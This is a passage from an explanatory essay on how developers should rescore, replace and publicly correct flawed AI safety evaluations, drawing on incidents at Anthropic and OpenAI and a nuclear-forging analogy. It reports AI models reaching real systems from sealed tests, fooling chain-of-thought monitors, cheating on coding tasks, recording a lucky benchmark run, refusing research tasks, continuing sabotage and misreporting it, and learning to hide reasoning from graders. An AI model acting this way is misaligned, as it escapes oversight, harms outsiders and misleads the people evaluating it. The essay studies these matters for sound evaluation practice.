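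The right way to score attempts in which the model cheated depends on what the developer is claiming, so better records alone would not have settled the question. Cheating is a failure if the claim is that the model reliably completes long tasks as instructed. But if the claim is that the model can't complete them, counting cheating as failure is the least cautious choice, because copying an answer doesn't show whether the model could have found it itself. Here a cheating attempt is best treated as missing information, like a broken task, and the developer should report the full range of possible results.

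### What a search of old transcripts can find

Developers can also use stored transcripts to answer questions that nobody thought to ask when the test ran. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had ever reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, and the earliest then known dated from April. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the other. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after recording the scores, the incidents might never have been found.

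The search was fast partly because an AI agent did much of it. But in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

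This is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to test a search thoroughly. A method that misses one incident in five would still have a 41% chance of finding all four. A developer can run a more thorough test by planting artificial examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

Anthropic also changed its mind about what the transcripts meant. In July it wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written. After a closer reading and further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation. It is easier to establish from a transcript what a model did than why. This matters if Model M's developer wants to argue that 20 of the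 failures had nothing to do with the missing tool.

The same investigation exposed a risk in using AI to read transcripts. Anthropic found that monitors reading a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. The model's insistence that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitors too. An AI grader rescoring E1 could be misled in the same way if Model M confidently explains why a task is impossible, so people should check a sample of the grader's decisions against the commands Model M actually ran.

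### How to keep a reconstruction honest

Anyone reconstructing a result usually knows roughly what each choice will produce. Model M's developer missed its limit by 0.2 percentage points and could easily find a method that passes. A simpler textbook formula for the 95% interval gives an upper end of 8.9%, although the formula is unreliable for small percentages. A 90% Wilson interval gives 9.2%. The developer could defend either in a technical appendix, and few readers would ask why it had changed methods.

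The developer should write down how it will treat broken tasks, refusals and cheating before it sees any scores, ideally before the original test. STREAM encourages part of this by asking developers to state whether they set their thresholds before or after running a test. It is too late to do this for E1 because everyone involved already knows that Model M solved 8 of the 150 working tasks, so the developer should keep the old rule unchanged, including the 95% Wilson interval and the 10% limit.

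When two methods are equally reasonable, the developer can choose between them on grounds other than the result each one gives. METR compared its curves by leaving out the results for one family of tasks at a time and checking how well each curve predicted them. A version that gave every model the same steepness predicted them best. This way of choosing is fairer because it doesn't depend on which curve suits a particular safety case.

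**The developer should report every defensible rescoring.** For E1, it should publish the 4%, 5.3% and 29% figures together and explain what each assumes. If Model M had passed under all three, the broken tasks wouldn't have mattered much. But it passes only if the broken tasks count as failures, which is the mistake that led to the withdrawal, so the developer can't use E1 to support the safety case again.

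**An independent analyst should repeat the analysis.** They should start from the raw transcripts, because anyone who starts from the developer's table of scores will inherit its errors. Kirgis and colleagues asked AI graders whether each τ-Bench answer deserved to pass and, as a useful precaution, didn't tell them whether it had. After finishing, the researchers learned that another team had already found many of the same faults. Similar conclusions from two teams working separately are better evidence than either team's confidence in its own work.

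Independent checks are still rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

METR makes its results easier to check than most, because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, redid the calculation with a different statistical method. In the comments, a statistician who does some work for METR agreed with the post's approach to 80% horizons, which he had used in his own model. Another commenter pointed out that the public files contain only one data point per task, too little to learn much from. A developer that wants a real check should give the analyst everything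 it has, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

**The developer needs to prove that nobody has altered the records.** It can do this with little effort by using hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different code. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends adding hashes to the run record as soon as a run finishes, and having software reject any run whose hashes don't match its files. If Model M's developer had sent E1's hashes to an outside evaluator on the day of the test, anyone could now confirm that the transcripts are the originals. The hashes would have revealed nothing about the test, so confidentiality is no reason to withhold them. If the developer computes them only after finding the fault, it can prove only that nothing has changed since then.

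A hash can't show that a record was accurate in the first place. The nuclear industry ran into this problem with paper files.

### Creusot Forge and Fessenheim 2

In 2008 Creusot Forge, a French plant owned by the reactor builder Areva NP (now Framatome), forged a large steel part for a steam generator. France's nuclear regulator, ASN, certified the generator in 2012, and the utility EDF installed it in reactor 2 at Fessenheim. A later review of the plant's manufacturing records found that the forging had not followed the technical file ASN had received. Nobody had told ASN about the deviation. According to Framatome, the problem was how much of the steel ingot the forge had cut off, which matters because impurities tend to collect at an ingot's ends.

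The certificate was therefore based on an inaccurate description of the part, much as the safety case for Model M was based on a test of 200 tasks of which only 150 worked. Neither discovery showed that the product was dangerous. ASN still suspended the certificate on 18 July 2016, and the reactor, which had been offline for checks since June, had to stay shut down.

Old records could explain what had gone wrong but couldn't show that the steel was strong enough. Areva NP sent ASN a new file in July 2017. According to ASN (2018), it relied on inspections of the generator itself and on chemical and mechanical tests of full-size replica parts. An independent organisation monitored the mechanical tests. ASN's technical advisers assessed the file, and an expert committee considered it on 27 February 2018. ASN lifted the suspension on 12 March, almost 20 months after imposing it, though Framatome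 dates the published decision to 9 March. NucNet's *France's Regulator Says Fessenheim-2 Steam Generator Is Fit For Service* (2018) gave 31 March as the expected restart date.

ASN concluded that the irregularity did not make the generator unfit for service, so the original claim turned out to be right. ASN still required a suspension while the question was open, a review of the records, new physical evidence, and independent scrutiny, which is nearly everything a careful developer would want after withdrawing a test result. It also stated that lifting the suspension did not prejudge any legal proceedings over the irregularities at the forge, so a supplier may still have to answer for a bad result after a good one has replaced it.

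In case other parts were affected too, ASN ordered EDF in September 2017 to review the forge's production files for every reactor in service. EDF had to submit the results for each reactor at least two months before it restarted from its next refuelling, and to finish the review by the end of 2018. For the first reactors, ASN asked for further justification of some deviations but found none that required a repair or replacement before restart.

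If Model M's developer has kept the exact version of the model, it can run the 50 repaired tasks on an identical copy. Areva NP, by contrast, had to test replicas, presumably because cutting samples from the generator would have ruined it, and then argue that the replicas were similar enough to the real part. If the developer has deleted or overwritten that version of Model M, it can't learn even from complete transcripts what the model would have done with the missing tool.

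## Replacing the result with new evidence

The old records show only that E1's true score is somewhere between 4% and 29%, so Model M's developer needs new evidence. The developer has four options, listed below with rough guesses of their costs and delays for a case like this one.

| Option | Cost | Delay | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the repaired test | Low: 50 runs and a check of the environment | Days, if the same model still exists | The repair works and nothing else has changed |
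| Run a different test of the same claim | High: new tasks and people to calibrate them | Weeks or months | The new test bears on the same claim and does not share the fault |
| Use evidence from deployment | Low for the developer, but outsiders bear the risk | Months | Customers used the model in the ways the claim covers, and somebody would have noticed an attack |
| Narrow the claim | Lost uses and customers | Days | The remaining evidence supports the narrower claim, and real use stays within it |

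### What counts as a replacement

New evidence must bear on the same claim as the withdrawn result. A test of whether Model M writes convincing phishing emails may provide some evidence about cyber risk, but it can't replace a test of whether the model can take over a network.

The new test must also use the same model version and settings as the claim. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a bug that had limited its tests to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take in at once), even for models that can handle a million. The company reran the tests for Claude Opus 4.6, published the updated scores, and said the changes did not affect its earlier conclusions.

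The testers must try at least as hard as before to draw out the model's ability. This can conflict with keeping the settings the same. If better tools for hacking agents have appeared since E1, attackers can use them too, and a rerun with the old tools would measure only what the model can do with outdated tools. Using the new tools on only the 50 repaired tasks would produce a score that mixes two levels of effort. In that case, the developer should rerun all 200 tasks with the better tools and let the new test supersede E1.

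The new test must not share the old test's fault. Tests from the same builder can easily share a fault. Anthropic found that all four of its known cases of unintended internet access came from evaluations built by one partner. Some faults are more widespread. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an evaluator that dropped one of those tests because of cheating could not assume another was free of it.

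Finally, the test must be able to detect hacking ability in a model that has it. The developer can check this by giving the repaired tasks to a model that it already knows is a capable hacker. If that model also fails, Model M's failure is very weak evidence that Model M can't hack.

### Rerunning the fifty tasks

Suppose the developer still has the exact version of Model M and writes down its plan before the rerun. Someone first runs a known solution through each of the 50 tasks. Model M then gets one attempt at each task, with the original prompts, tools and limits. If a run crashes, a person who does not know whether Model M solved the task uses the logs to decide whether to repeat the run. The developer will add the successes to the 8 from the 150 sound tasks and apply the old rule that the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval must stay below 10%.

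If Model M solves three of the tasks, its total is 11 out of 200 (5.5%), with an interval of 3.1% to 9.6%, and E1 is restored. If it solves four, its total is 12 out of 200 (6.0%), the upper end of the interval is 10.2%, and E1 stays withdrawn.

With any pass mark, one task can decide the result, even when the scores are as close as 5.5% and 6.0%. But a developer that forgives one extra success will find it hard to refuse the next. The likelihood ratio can reflect the small difference more smoothly. E1's ratio of 6 came from a score of 8, so a score of 11, which only just passes, probably deserves a ratio slightly below 6.

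Even if E1 regained its full ratio of 6, the safety case would still fall short. With E2 on the faulty image counting for 1.5 and E3 for 2, the odds would be 18 to 1, or 94.7%, and the developer requires 95%. The ratios are too rough to distinguish 94.7% from 95%, but rounding up would mean abandoning the standard when it became inconvenient. The outside evaluator should therefore repeat E2 as well. If Model M failed all ten attempts on a working network, E2's ratio would return to 4 and the developer's confidence to 98%.

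### When old and new runs can be pooled

The developer plans to combine 150 old attempts with 50 new ones. This is legitimate if the model, settings and grader are the same and the fault did not affect the 150. It also matters that the developer chose which tasks to rerun because of the missing tool, not because of their scores. If it had chosen tasks because Model M had solved them, some of the successes would have disappeared in the rerun by chance.

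The developer can also rerun the 8 tasks Model M solved before, to check that nothing else has changed. If the model now solves only one of them, somebody has probably altered it or its safeguards. The developer should not count these reruns in the score.

Rerunning all 200 tasks may tempt the developer to count only the new run, although a full rerun looks more thorough. If Model M solves 5 of the 150 sound tasks the second time, counting only that run would discard three earlier successes that no fault explains.

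Under FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a drug laboratory that has clearly identified an error replaces the original result with the retest, but must keep all the original data. If it finds no error, it has no scientific basis for discarding a failing result in favour of a passing one. Applied to E1, this rule means replacing the 50 broken attempts and keeping the other 150.

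The guidance also warns against averaging an original failure with its retests. In its example, a drug must contain between 90% and 110% of the stated dose. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which passes, though the retests tend to confirm the original failure. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average but suggest that the measurements may be unreliable. A developer that runs its suite several times should likewise publish each score along with the average.

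### Why the developer cannot repeat the test until it passes

Suppose Model M has a 10% chance of solving each of the 50 repaired tasks. On average it would solve five and fail the rule, but it has about a 25% chance of solving three or fewer and passing. If the developer ran the tasks up to five times and stopped at the first pass, the chance of passing would rise to about 76%, assuming the runs are independent, and the published result would look the same as an honest pass.

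FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific. It tells laboratories to set the maximum number of retests in advance and not to change it in response to the results. It often recommends that a second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, do some of the retests. Once a batch is rejected, the laboratory may run as many tests as it likes to find the cause. Similarly, if Model M fails by solving four tasks, its developer may run more tests for months to find out why, but can't use those runs to turn the failure into a pass.

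AI models can also rerun a test and record the luckiest result. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster, and the model finished by running about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a lucky 7.473 as a new best. If an AI agent manages reruns, the developer should therefore set the number of runs and keep a log that the agent can't edit.

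Some statisticians would object that the decision to stop does not matter. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains the Bayesian view that conclusions depend only on the data and the starting beliefs, not on the rule that ended the testing. This is a good argument for continuing to collect data, but it requires the developer to count all of it. If Model M solved 6, 5 and then 3 of the 50 tasks, a Bayesian would use all 14 successes in 150 attempts. A developer who tests until the model passes cheats by discarding the first two results. *Knowing When to Stop* also requires that the order of the tasks doesn't bias the early results and that the model doesn't change during the test.

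The developer's rule uses a Wilson interval, whose error rate applies only if the results are checked once, after a fixed number of tasks. Checking the results as they arrive requires a method designed for that. *CITE* (2026) offers one for a different problem, confirming which answer a language model gives most often. In tests on language models, it confirmed answers less often than a method that allows only one check, by at most 8.7 percentage points. For 50 tasks that take a few days, fixing the number in advance is simpler.

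### Evidence from deployment

A long record of harmless use can support the claim without any new test. Engineers have studied how strongly such a record supports claims about safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many times such software must work before an assessor can be about 99% sure that it will also work the next 46 times.

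| Failures so far | Total uses needed, if every failure rate was equally likely at the start | Total uses needed under one set of more cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

Because a failure weakens the evidence so much, the engineers might want to fix the software and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that this is less cautious than keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assuming that the fix changed nothing. If a customer had used Model M in an attack in March and the developer had then retrained the model, a clean record since April would be weaker evidence than it looked.

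These figures assume that the uses are independent, but thousands of similar customer sessions may be little more informative than one. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that without this assumption, an assessor who starts with too little confidence can eventually become less confident as failure-free operation continues. In some scenarios, a few failures would have been more reassuring than none. One explanation is that an unbroken run of successes may mean the software keeps facing the same easy conditions.

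Model M's developer has restricted who can use the model to run commands on other machines, so the record since then contains little evidence about unrestricted use. Lifting the restriction to collect that evidence would expose outsiders to the risk that the evidence is supposed to rule out.

The record from before the restriction is still evidence. If the developer gives it a ratio of 1.5, as in the earlier calculation, and combines it with a restored E1, the odds rise from 18:1 to 27:1, a probability of 96.4%. The developer could then release the model without repeating E2. But adding weak evidence because it had just missed the target would be much like running the test once more. The developer should decide whether to count the record before it sees the result of the rerun.

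### Narrowing the claim

The developer could give up the original claim and defend a narrower one, such as that Model M cannot attack a small company network when it cannot run commands on other machines. That claim is easy to defend because the restriction prevents the model from carrying out an attack itself.

Customers could still ask the restricted model for advice and type the commands themselves. E1 and E2 tested what Model M does on its own, and neither measured how much its advice helps a novice. The narrower claim doesn't cover this danger, so the safety case needs a separate claim about it, with its own evidence.

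Changing the pass mark does not count as narrowing the claim. If Model M solved 12 of the 200 tasks, the developer could truthfully write that its success rate is probably below 11%. The developer would then have to explain why 11% is safe when it had said before the test that the limit was 10%.

### Replacement evidence after a training error at OpenAI

OpenAI had to replace evidence after an error in training, which is harder to undo than an error in a test. It found that during some of its reinforcement learning, the AI graders that helped set the rewards could see the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. That could teach a model to hide suspicious thoughts and still act on them, so reasoning with no suspicious thoughts in it would be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

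Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's case that the error did little damage. Redwood, an AI safety research group, saw an early draft of OpenAI's analysis, which had two main lines of evidence. The graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and a score for how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

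The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the error had added. This does not mean an 80% chance that the models are safe. To use invented numbers, if the error had raised someone's estimate of a danger from 2% to 12%, removing 80% of the increase would lower it to 4%.

The remaining concern was mostly about rare thoughts. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the episodes that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked it down only in those episodes. Over a long training run, the model might stop mentioning the wish and otherwise write as before. The overall score would not change, and OpenAI could not detect any change in the graders' average rewards. The reviewer thought it unlikely (roughly 3%) that the training had taught the models to hide something like this. If it had, OpenAI would have lost evidence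 of misalignment and could pass the problem on to later models that learn from these models' output.

OpenAI had also run several experiments on how much training of this kind it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model did. The reviewer found the experiments convincing for the properties they tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but suggested that a habit of mentioning bad intentions might disappear at a different speed, so in the terms used for E1 they were a good test of a neighbouring claim.

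Undisclosed facts limited the review. The size of OpenAI's training runs is commercially sensitive, so the reviewer could not work out in public whether a weak pressure would matter if repeated often enough. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes, and 0.1% of those is 15 in a million episodes. The reviewer gives ten times that figure, apparently by mistake, and then argues that even this small fraction of OpenAI's training might exceed the amount in almost all published research on the question. That argument is less certain with the smaller number. OpenAI staff also told the reviewer that they thought the rare-thoughts scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

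OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. The reviewer then judged the analysis by three standards. The analysis looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes that the missing facts favour OpenAI, and somewhat worse to one who ignores every claim without published support. It is "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspects that OpenAI chose what to report to persuade. A safety case should aim for at least the middle standard, because its purpose is to let readers check a developer's confidence.

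### When a new method replaces an old one

A replacement test may be better than the original but hard to compare with it. AISI's tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research are an example. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that AISI first reported in November 2025. In it, four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early copy of Claude Opus 4.5, played a research assistant inside an AI company. The researchers found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research they considered inappropriate.

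UK AISI then expanded the test to 297 scenarios and ran it on four other models. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) again reports no spontaneous sabotage. It also reports that Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never refused, which it calls an improvement over earlier models.

The improvement may be real, but AISI changed the test as well as the models. The first version included scenarios in which the model worked with a simulated user, but in the second the model always worked alone. Souly and colleagues had found that details like this can affect refusals. When a model working alone stopped without doing the task, the test software sent it reminders to continue, and some models complied after two or three. Removing an instruction to look hard for misbehaviour also led to fewer refusals from Sonnet 4.5 and slightly more from Opus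 4.5. No model was tested in both rounds, so we can't tell from the results whether the models improved or the change in method made the difference.

An evaluator can solve this by running at least one old model on the new test. If Sonnet 4.5 still refused often in the 297 scenarios, the lower refusal rate would be due to the newer models rather than the change of test. Model M's developer should do the same with an earlier model if it replaces E1's tasks.

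The second finding of no sabotage is also stronger evidence than the first in one respect, because the model refused fewer tasks. A model can't sabotage a task it refuses, so the first result covered fewer completed tasks than there were scenarios.

UK AISI's new method also detected behaviour the old one could not, through an additional test that gave each model a history in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its report to the user didn't match its reasoning in 65% of cases. This test can't replace the test of spontaneous sabotage, because deployed models may never face such a history, and UK AISI says the link between continuing sabotage and starting it is unclear.

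### When the old test is no longer possible

**The model may be gone.** If a developer has retired a model and nobody uses it, the claim about its safety no longer matters by itself, but it still matters if a later model's safety case uses the old model as a baseline. If a newer and more capable model fails the repaired tasks, that is fairly good evidence that the older one would have failed too. If the newer model succeeds, we learn nothing about the older one. Souly and colleagues made a smaller substitution when the early copy of Opus 4.5 became unavailable for one comparison. They used the released version and explained that the two had behaved very similarly on other measures. A developer who substitutes one model for another should give at least that much justification.

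An outside evaluator may lose access to a model that still exists. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A developer that plans to replace a withdrawn result by having the same evaluator repeat the test should confirm early that both sides will agree to it.

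**The test may have become too easy.** Anthropic once used automated tests to rule out that its models could do the work of its researchers. Mythos Preview exceeded the limits on almost all of them, so the company stopped using them for this conclusion. It relied mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model, and gave examples of the model's mistakes. It also began to measure whether its models were improving faster than before. The latest rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. The company argued that human research had caused the gains it could identify, but acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

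Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research. This was an honest way to report the change. Still, outsiders with access can repeat an automated test but not a company's impressions of its own workplace. A developer that switches to such evidence should give it a smaller likelihood ratio, even if its staff are confident.

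**The model may recognise the test.** Replacing the test environment can help. AISI rebuilt its simulated workplace to copy how Anthropic's coding tool operates, and Sonnet 4.5 then judged the original more test-like than the new version 74% of the time. When AISI ran ordinary tasks from its own staff in the new environment, models could barely distinguish the results from real use. They could still pick out the sabotage scenarios because those tasks were unusually sensitive.

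Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion of being tested would matter less if the model met the same tasks in real use, since it would be just as suspicious there. This argument works for tests built from everyday work but is much weaker for tests of research sabotage because, as they acknowledge, companies probably do not yet give their models tasks with such high stakes.

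## Correcting the published record

Model M's developer has withdrawn E1, but the system card still reports that the model solved 8 of 200 tasks. Customers won't learn about the missing tool from the card. The developer has to correct the card and publish a notice explaining the change.

### What a correction notice should contain

A reader should be able to decide from the notice alone whether to do anything differently. That takes eight pieces of information.

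| The notice should give | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The result affected, under its original name | They can search for it in their own documents |
| The old and new values | They may remember only the number; if there is no new value, they should know that too |
| The fault | They can check their own tests for it |
| When the developer learned of it, and who found it | They can see how long the developer took to tell them |
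| The claims that relied on the result | They probably relied on a claim, and may never have heard of the test |
| The present status of those claims | They need to know whether each claim still stands, is weaker or is false |
| What the developer has done with the model | They may have to change how they use it |
| What evidence will follow, and by when | They can hold the developer to a date |

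If the developer does not yet know on the day of the withdrawal which claims relied on the result, it should publish what it knows and say that it is still tracing the rest. Readers could easily take silence to mean that no claim relied on the result.

The developer should also keep the old card online with its original date. Anyone who later judges the decision to release Model M will need to see what the developer believed at the time, and readers need both versions to check that the notice lists every change.

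People may keep citing the old card after it has been corrected. The developer can reduce this risk by printing a warning at the top of the old version, with a link to the notice. Without a warning, an old copy can mislead people for years. Anthropic's first version of its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 still has its own web address and opens with no changelog, so someone who follows an old link sees no sign that the company later corrected it.

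### Anthropic's changelogs

Anthropic prints a dated changelog at the front of many of its system cards. Without these changelogs, outsiders could not criticise its corrections in detail.

One of Anthropic's tests measures how often a model cheats on coding tasks that it can't solve honestly, for example because the software that checks the answer contains a bug. Cheating includes writing code that just outputs the expected answer. On 2 September 2025, Anthropic corrected the rates for models that had been told not to cheat. The rate for Claude Opus 4 rose from 5% to 19%, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 10% to 7%.

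A footnote gives the old and new values but says only that Anthropic "found an error" in the original number for Opus 4, without explaining the error or saying who found it. Anthropic had already published the correct numbers on 5 August in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, so two of its documents disagreed for four weeks.

Before the correction, Opus 4 seemed to cheat half as often as Sonnet 4, but it actually cheated nearly three times as often. Anthropic corrected the table but not the caption below it. The caption still ranks Opus 4 best on this measure and suggests that it may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4. It also says the instruction cut Opus 4's cheating by a factor of more than nine, but the corrected table shows a fall from 51% to 19%, a factor of 2.7.

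An earlier page of the card probably contains another uncorrected figure. Anthropic writes that cheating fell by an average of 67% from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, and by 69% to Sonnet 4. Anthropic gives no formula, but averaging the six rates in the corrected table reproduces the 69% for Sonnet 4 and gives 61% for Opus 4. Putting the old 5% back into the table gives 66%, close to the published 67%.

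Anthropic does not say whether the error affected a safety conclusion, though it could have done so in one sentence. The error probably didn't change the choice of safeguards, which was based mainly on tests related to weapons, hacking and autonomy.

**Claude Opus 4.5.** Anthropic had written that it trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. On 24 November 2025 it corrected this to say that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and public test puzzles. A chart in the system card had shown scores on the public test puzzles, some of which the model may therefore have seen before. Anthropic replaced those scores with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

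This entry clearly describes the error but gives neither the old nor the new scores and doesn't explain how the error happened. Anthropic adds that "all reported numbers" came from the semi-private set, which is hard to reconcile with its statement about the old chart. Perhaps Anthropic means the numbers in the text, or those in the corrected card. The entry doesn't mention safety conclusions, although Anthropic didn't use ARC-AGI-1 to decide on safeguards.

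A later changelog entry for the same card shows how easily readers can miss an important change. On 5 December Anthropic added a paragraph stating that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. The changelog lists this significant safety claim between a new link and a corrected caption.

The Claude Opus 4.6 entries are the best of the group. In February and March 2026, Anthropic lowered several scores because better detection software found cheating that the original software had missed.

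| Test | Old score | New score | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | Found 3 more cases of cheating |
| BrowseComp, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | Found 3 more cases and marked them wrong |
| BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | Found 11 cases, blocked the leaked answers and reran them; 8 were still correct |

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. Anthropic gives the old and new scores, the cause, and the shortcuts it took in the correction. It didn't rerun the single-agent test, and it rechecked only the best-scoring configuration, so the chart comparing single-agent configurations now mixes one checked score with several unchecked ones. The two BrowseComp rows were also corrected differently, because Anthropic did rerun the flagged questions in the multi-agent test. Most of those were answered correctly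 again, so the single-agent model might also have recovered some of its three flagged answers.

The changelog also corrects Anthropic's description of its commitment to write sabotage risk reports. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic had written that the commitment covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. It changed this to "all future frontier models" to match the Opus 4.5 card. The match is still imperfect, because the commitment in that card covers frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5. The difference is small, but a company could use the word "clearly" to justify skipping a report.

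Eleos AI Research conducted 259 interviews with two intermediate versions of Claude Mythos Preview and reported findings on the model's possible welfare. In the system card's changelog of 8 April 2026, Anthropic says it corrected its account of those findings to reflect the latest version of Eleos's report. It doesn't say which findings changed, so a reader who had quoted one would have to compare both editions of the card to learn whether it still held. When a developer corrects its account of an outside evaluator's work, it should state which findings changed and whether the evaluator revised them or the developer misreported them, because only misreporting is the developer's error.

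Anthropic also removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Opus 4.6. Here it did explain the mistake.

The most important change was in a separate document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which argues that the risk of seriously harmful autonomous actions by Mythos Preview is very low, though higher than for earlier models. Part of the evidence was a red-team exercise against the system that monitors the model's training. On 10 April Anthropic clarified that the red team had tested only one key component of that system.

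A test of one component is weaker evidence about the whole system, which could still fail where its parts connect. The overall conclusion may well still hold, because Anthropic had several other sources of evidence. But the company doesn't say whether it reconsidered the conclusion. There is again no changelog, but Anthropic's first version remains available at a separate address, so readers can compare the two versions to see what changed.

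Anthropic made a small correction to the card for Claude Opus 4.8, replacing "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in its description of one test. The correction is clear and brief, but a larger budget can raise a score, so a warning would have helped readers who compare models. The changelog for the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card lists corrections to the model's name on several charts alongside a new description of some safeguards that Anthropic had since changed. The new description is an update, because the old one was presumably true at the time. A changelog should separate updates from errors, or readers will misjudge how many mistakes the developer makes.

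The table compares the main corrections with the list of what a notice should contain. All the corrections are dated, but none gives the date Anthropic learned of the error.

| Correction | Old and new values | Cause | Who found it | Effect on a safety conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, cheating rates | Yes | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Opus 4.5, ARC-AGI-1 | For the training data, not the scores | No | No | Not mentioned |
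| Opus 4.6, benchmark scores | Yes | Yes | Partly: new detection software | Not mentioned |
| Mythos Preview, Eleos findings | No | Partly | No | Not mentioned |
| Mythos Preview, test of monitoring | Yes, in words | No | No | Not mentioned |

Anthropic sometimes reports how new information affects its conclusions. After fixing the context bug in its tests of Opus 4.6, it wrote that the new scores did not change its earlier conclusions. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A changelog entry about a safety test could likewise give the old judgement, the new one and the reason in one line.

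### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI changed several figures in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra without publishing a notice. People know about the changes because the Internet Archive had saved copies of the page, which Forlini compared in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI published the announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, took it down, and republished it that afternoon with different numbers. Some of those numbers had changed again by the following evening.

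| Figure | First version | Later on 3 September | By the evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Not every change favoured Astra. For example, OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a healthcare test.

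OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. It would not say why it had taken the page down, but said the reason was unrelated to the figures.

Ordinary variation could explain a small change, such as the rise in Astra's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%, but it is a poor explanation for the hallucination rates, because both models' rates returned to exactly their original values. More likely, OpenAI had two sets of measurements and switched between them. OpenAI may have had a good reason for that, but it would need to state it. "A few percentage points" is also a large margin for a rate this low, since a fall from 4.2% to 2% cuts Astra's errors by more than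 half.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that a company can very quickly rerun a test under different conditions and that better numbers help its marketing. They also criticised Astra's system card for giving barely any detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, outsiders can't judge OpenAI's explanation. If the test had 500 questions, the two rates would represent 21 and 10 errors, and their 95% intervals would overlap (2.8 to 6.3% and 1.1 to 3.6%). With 5,000 questions, the intervals would be far apart, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

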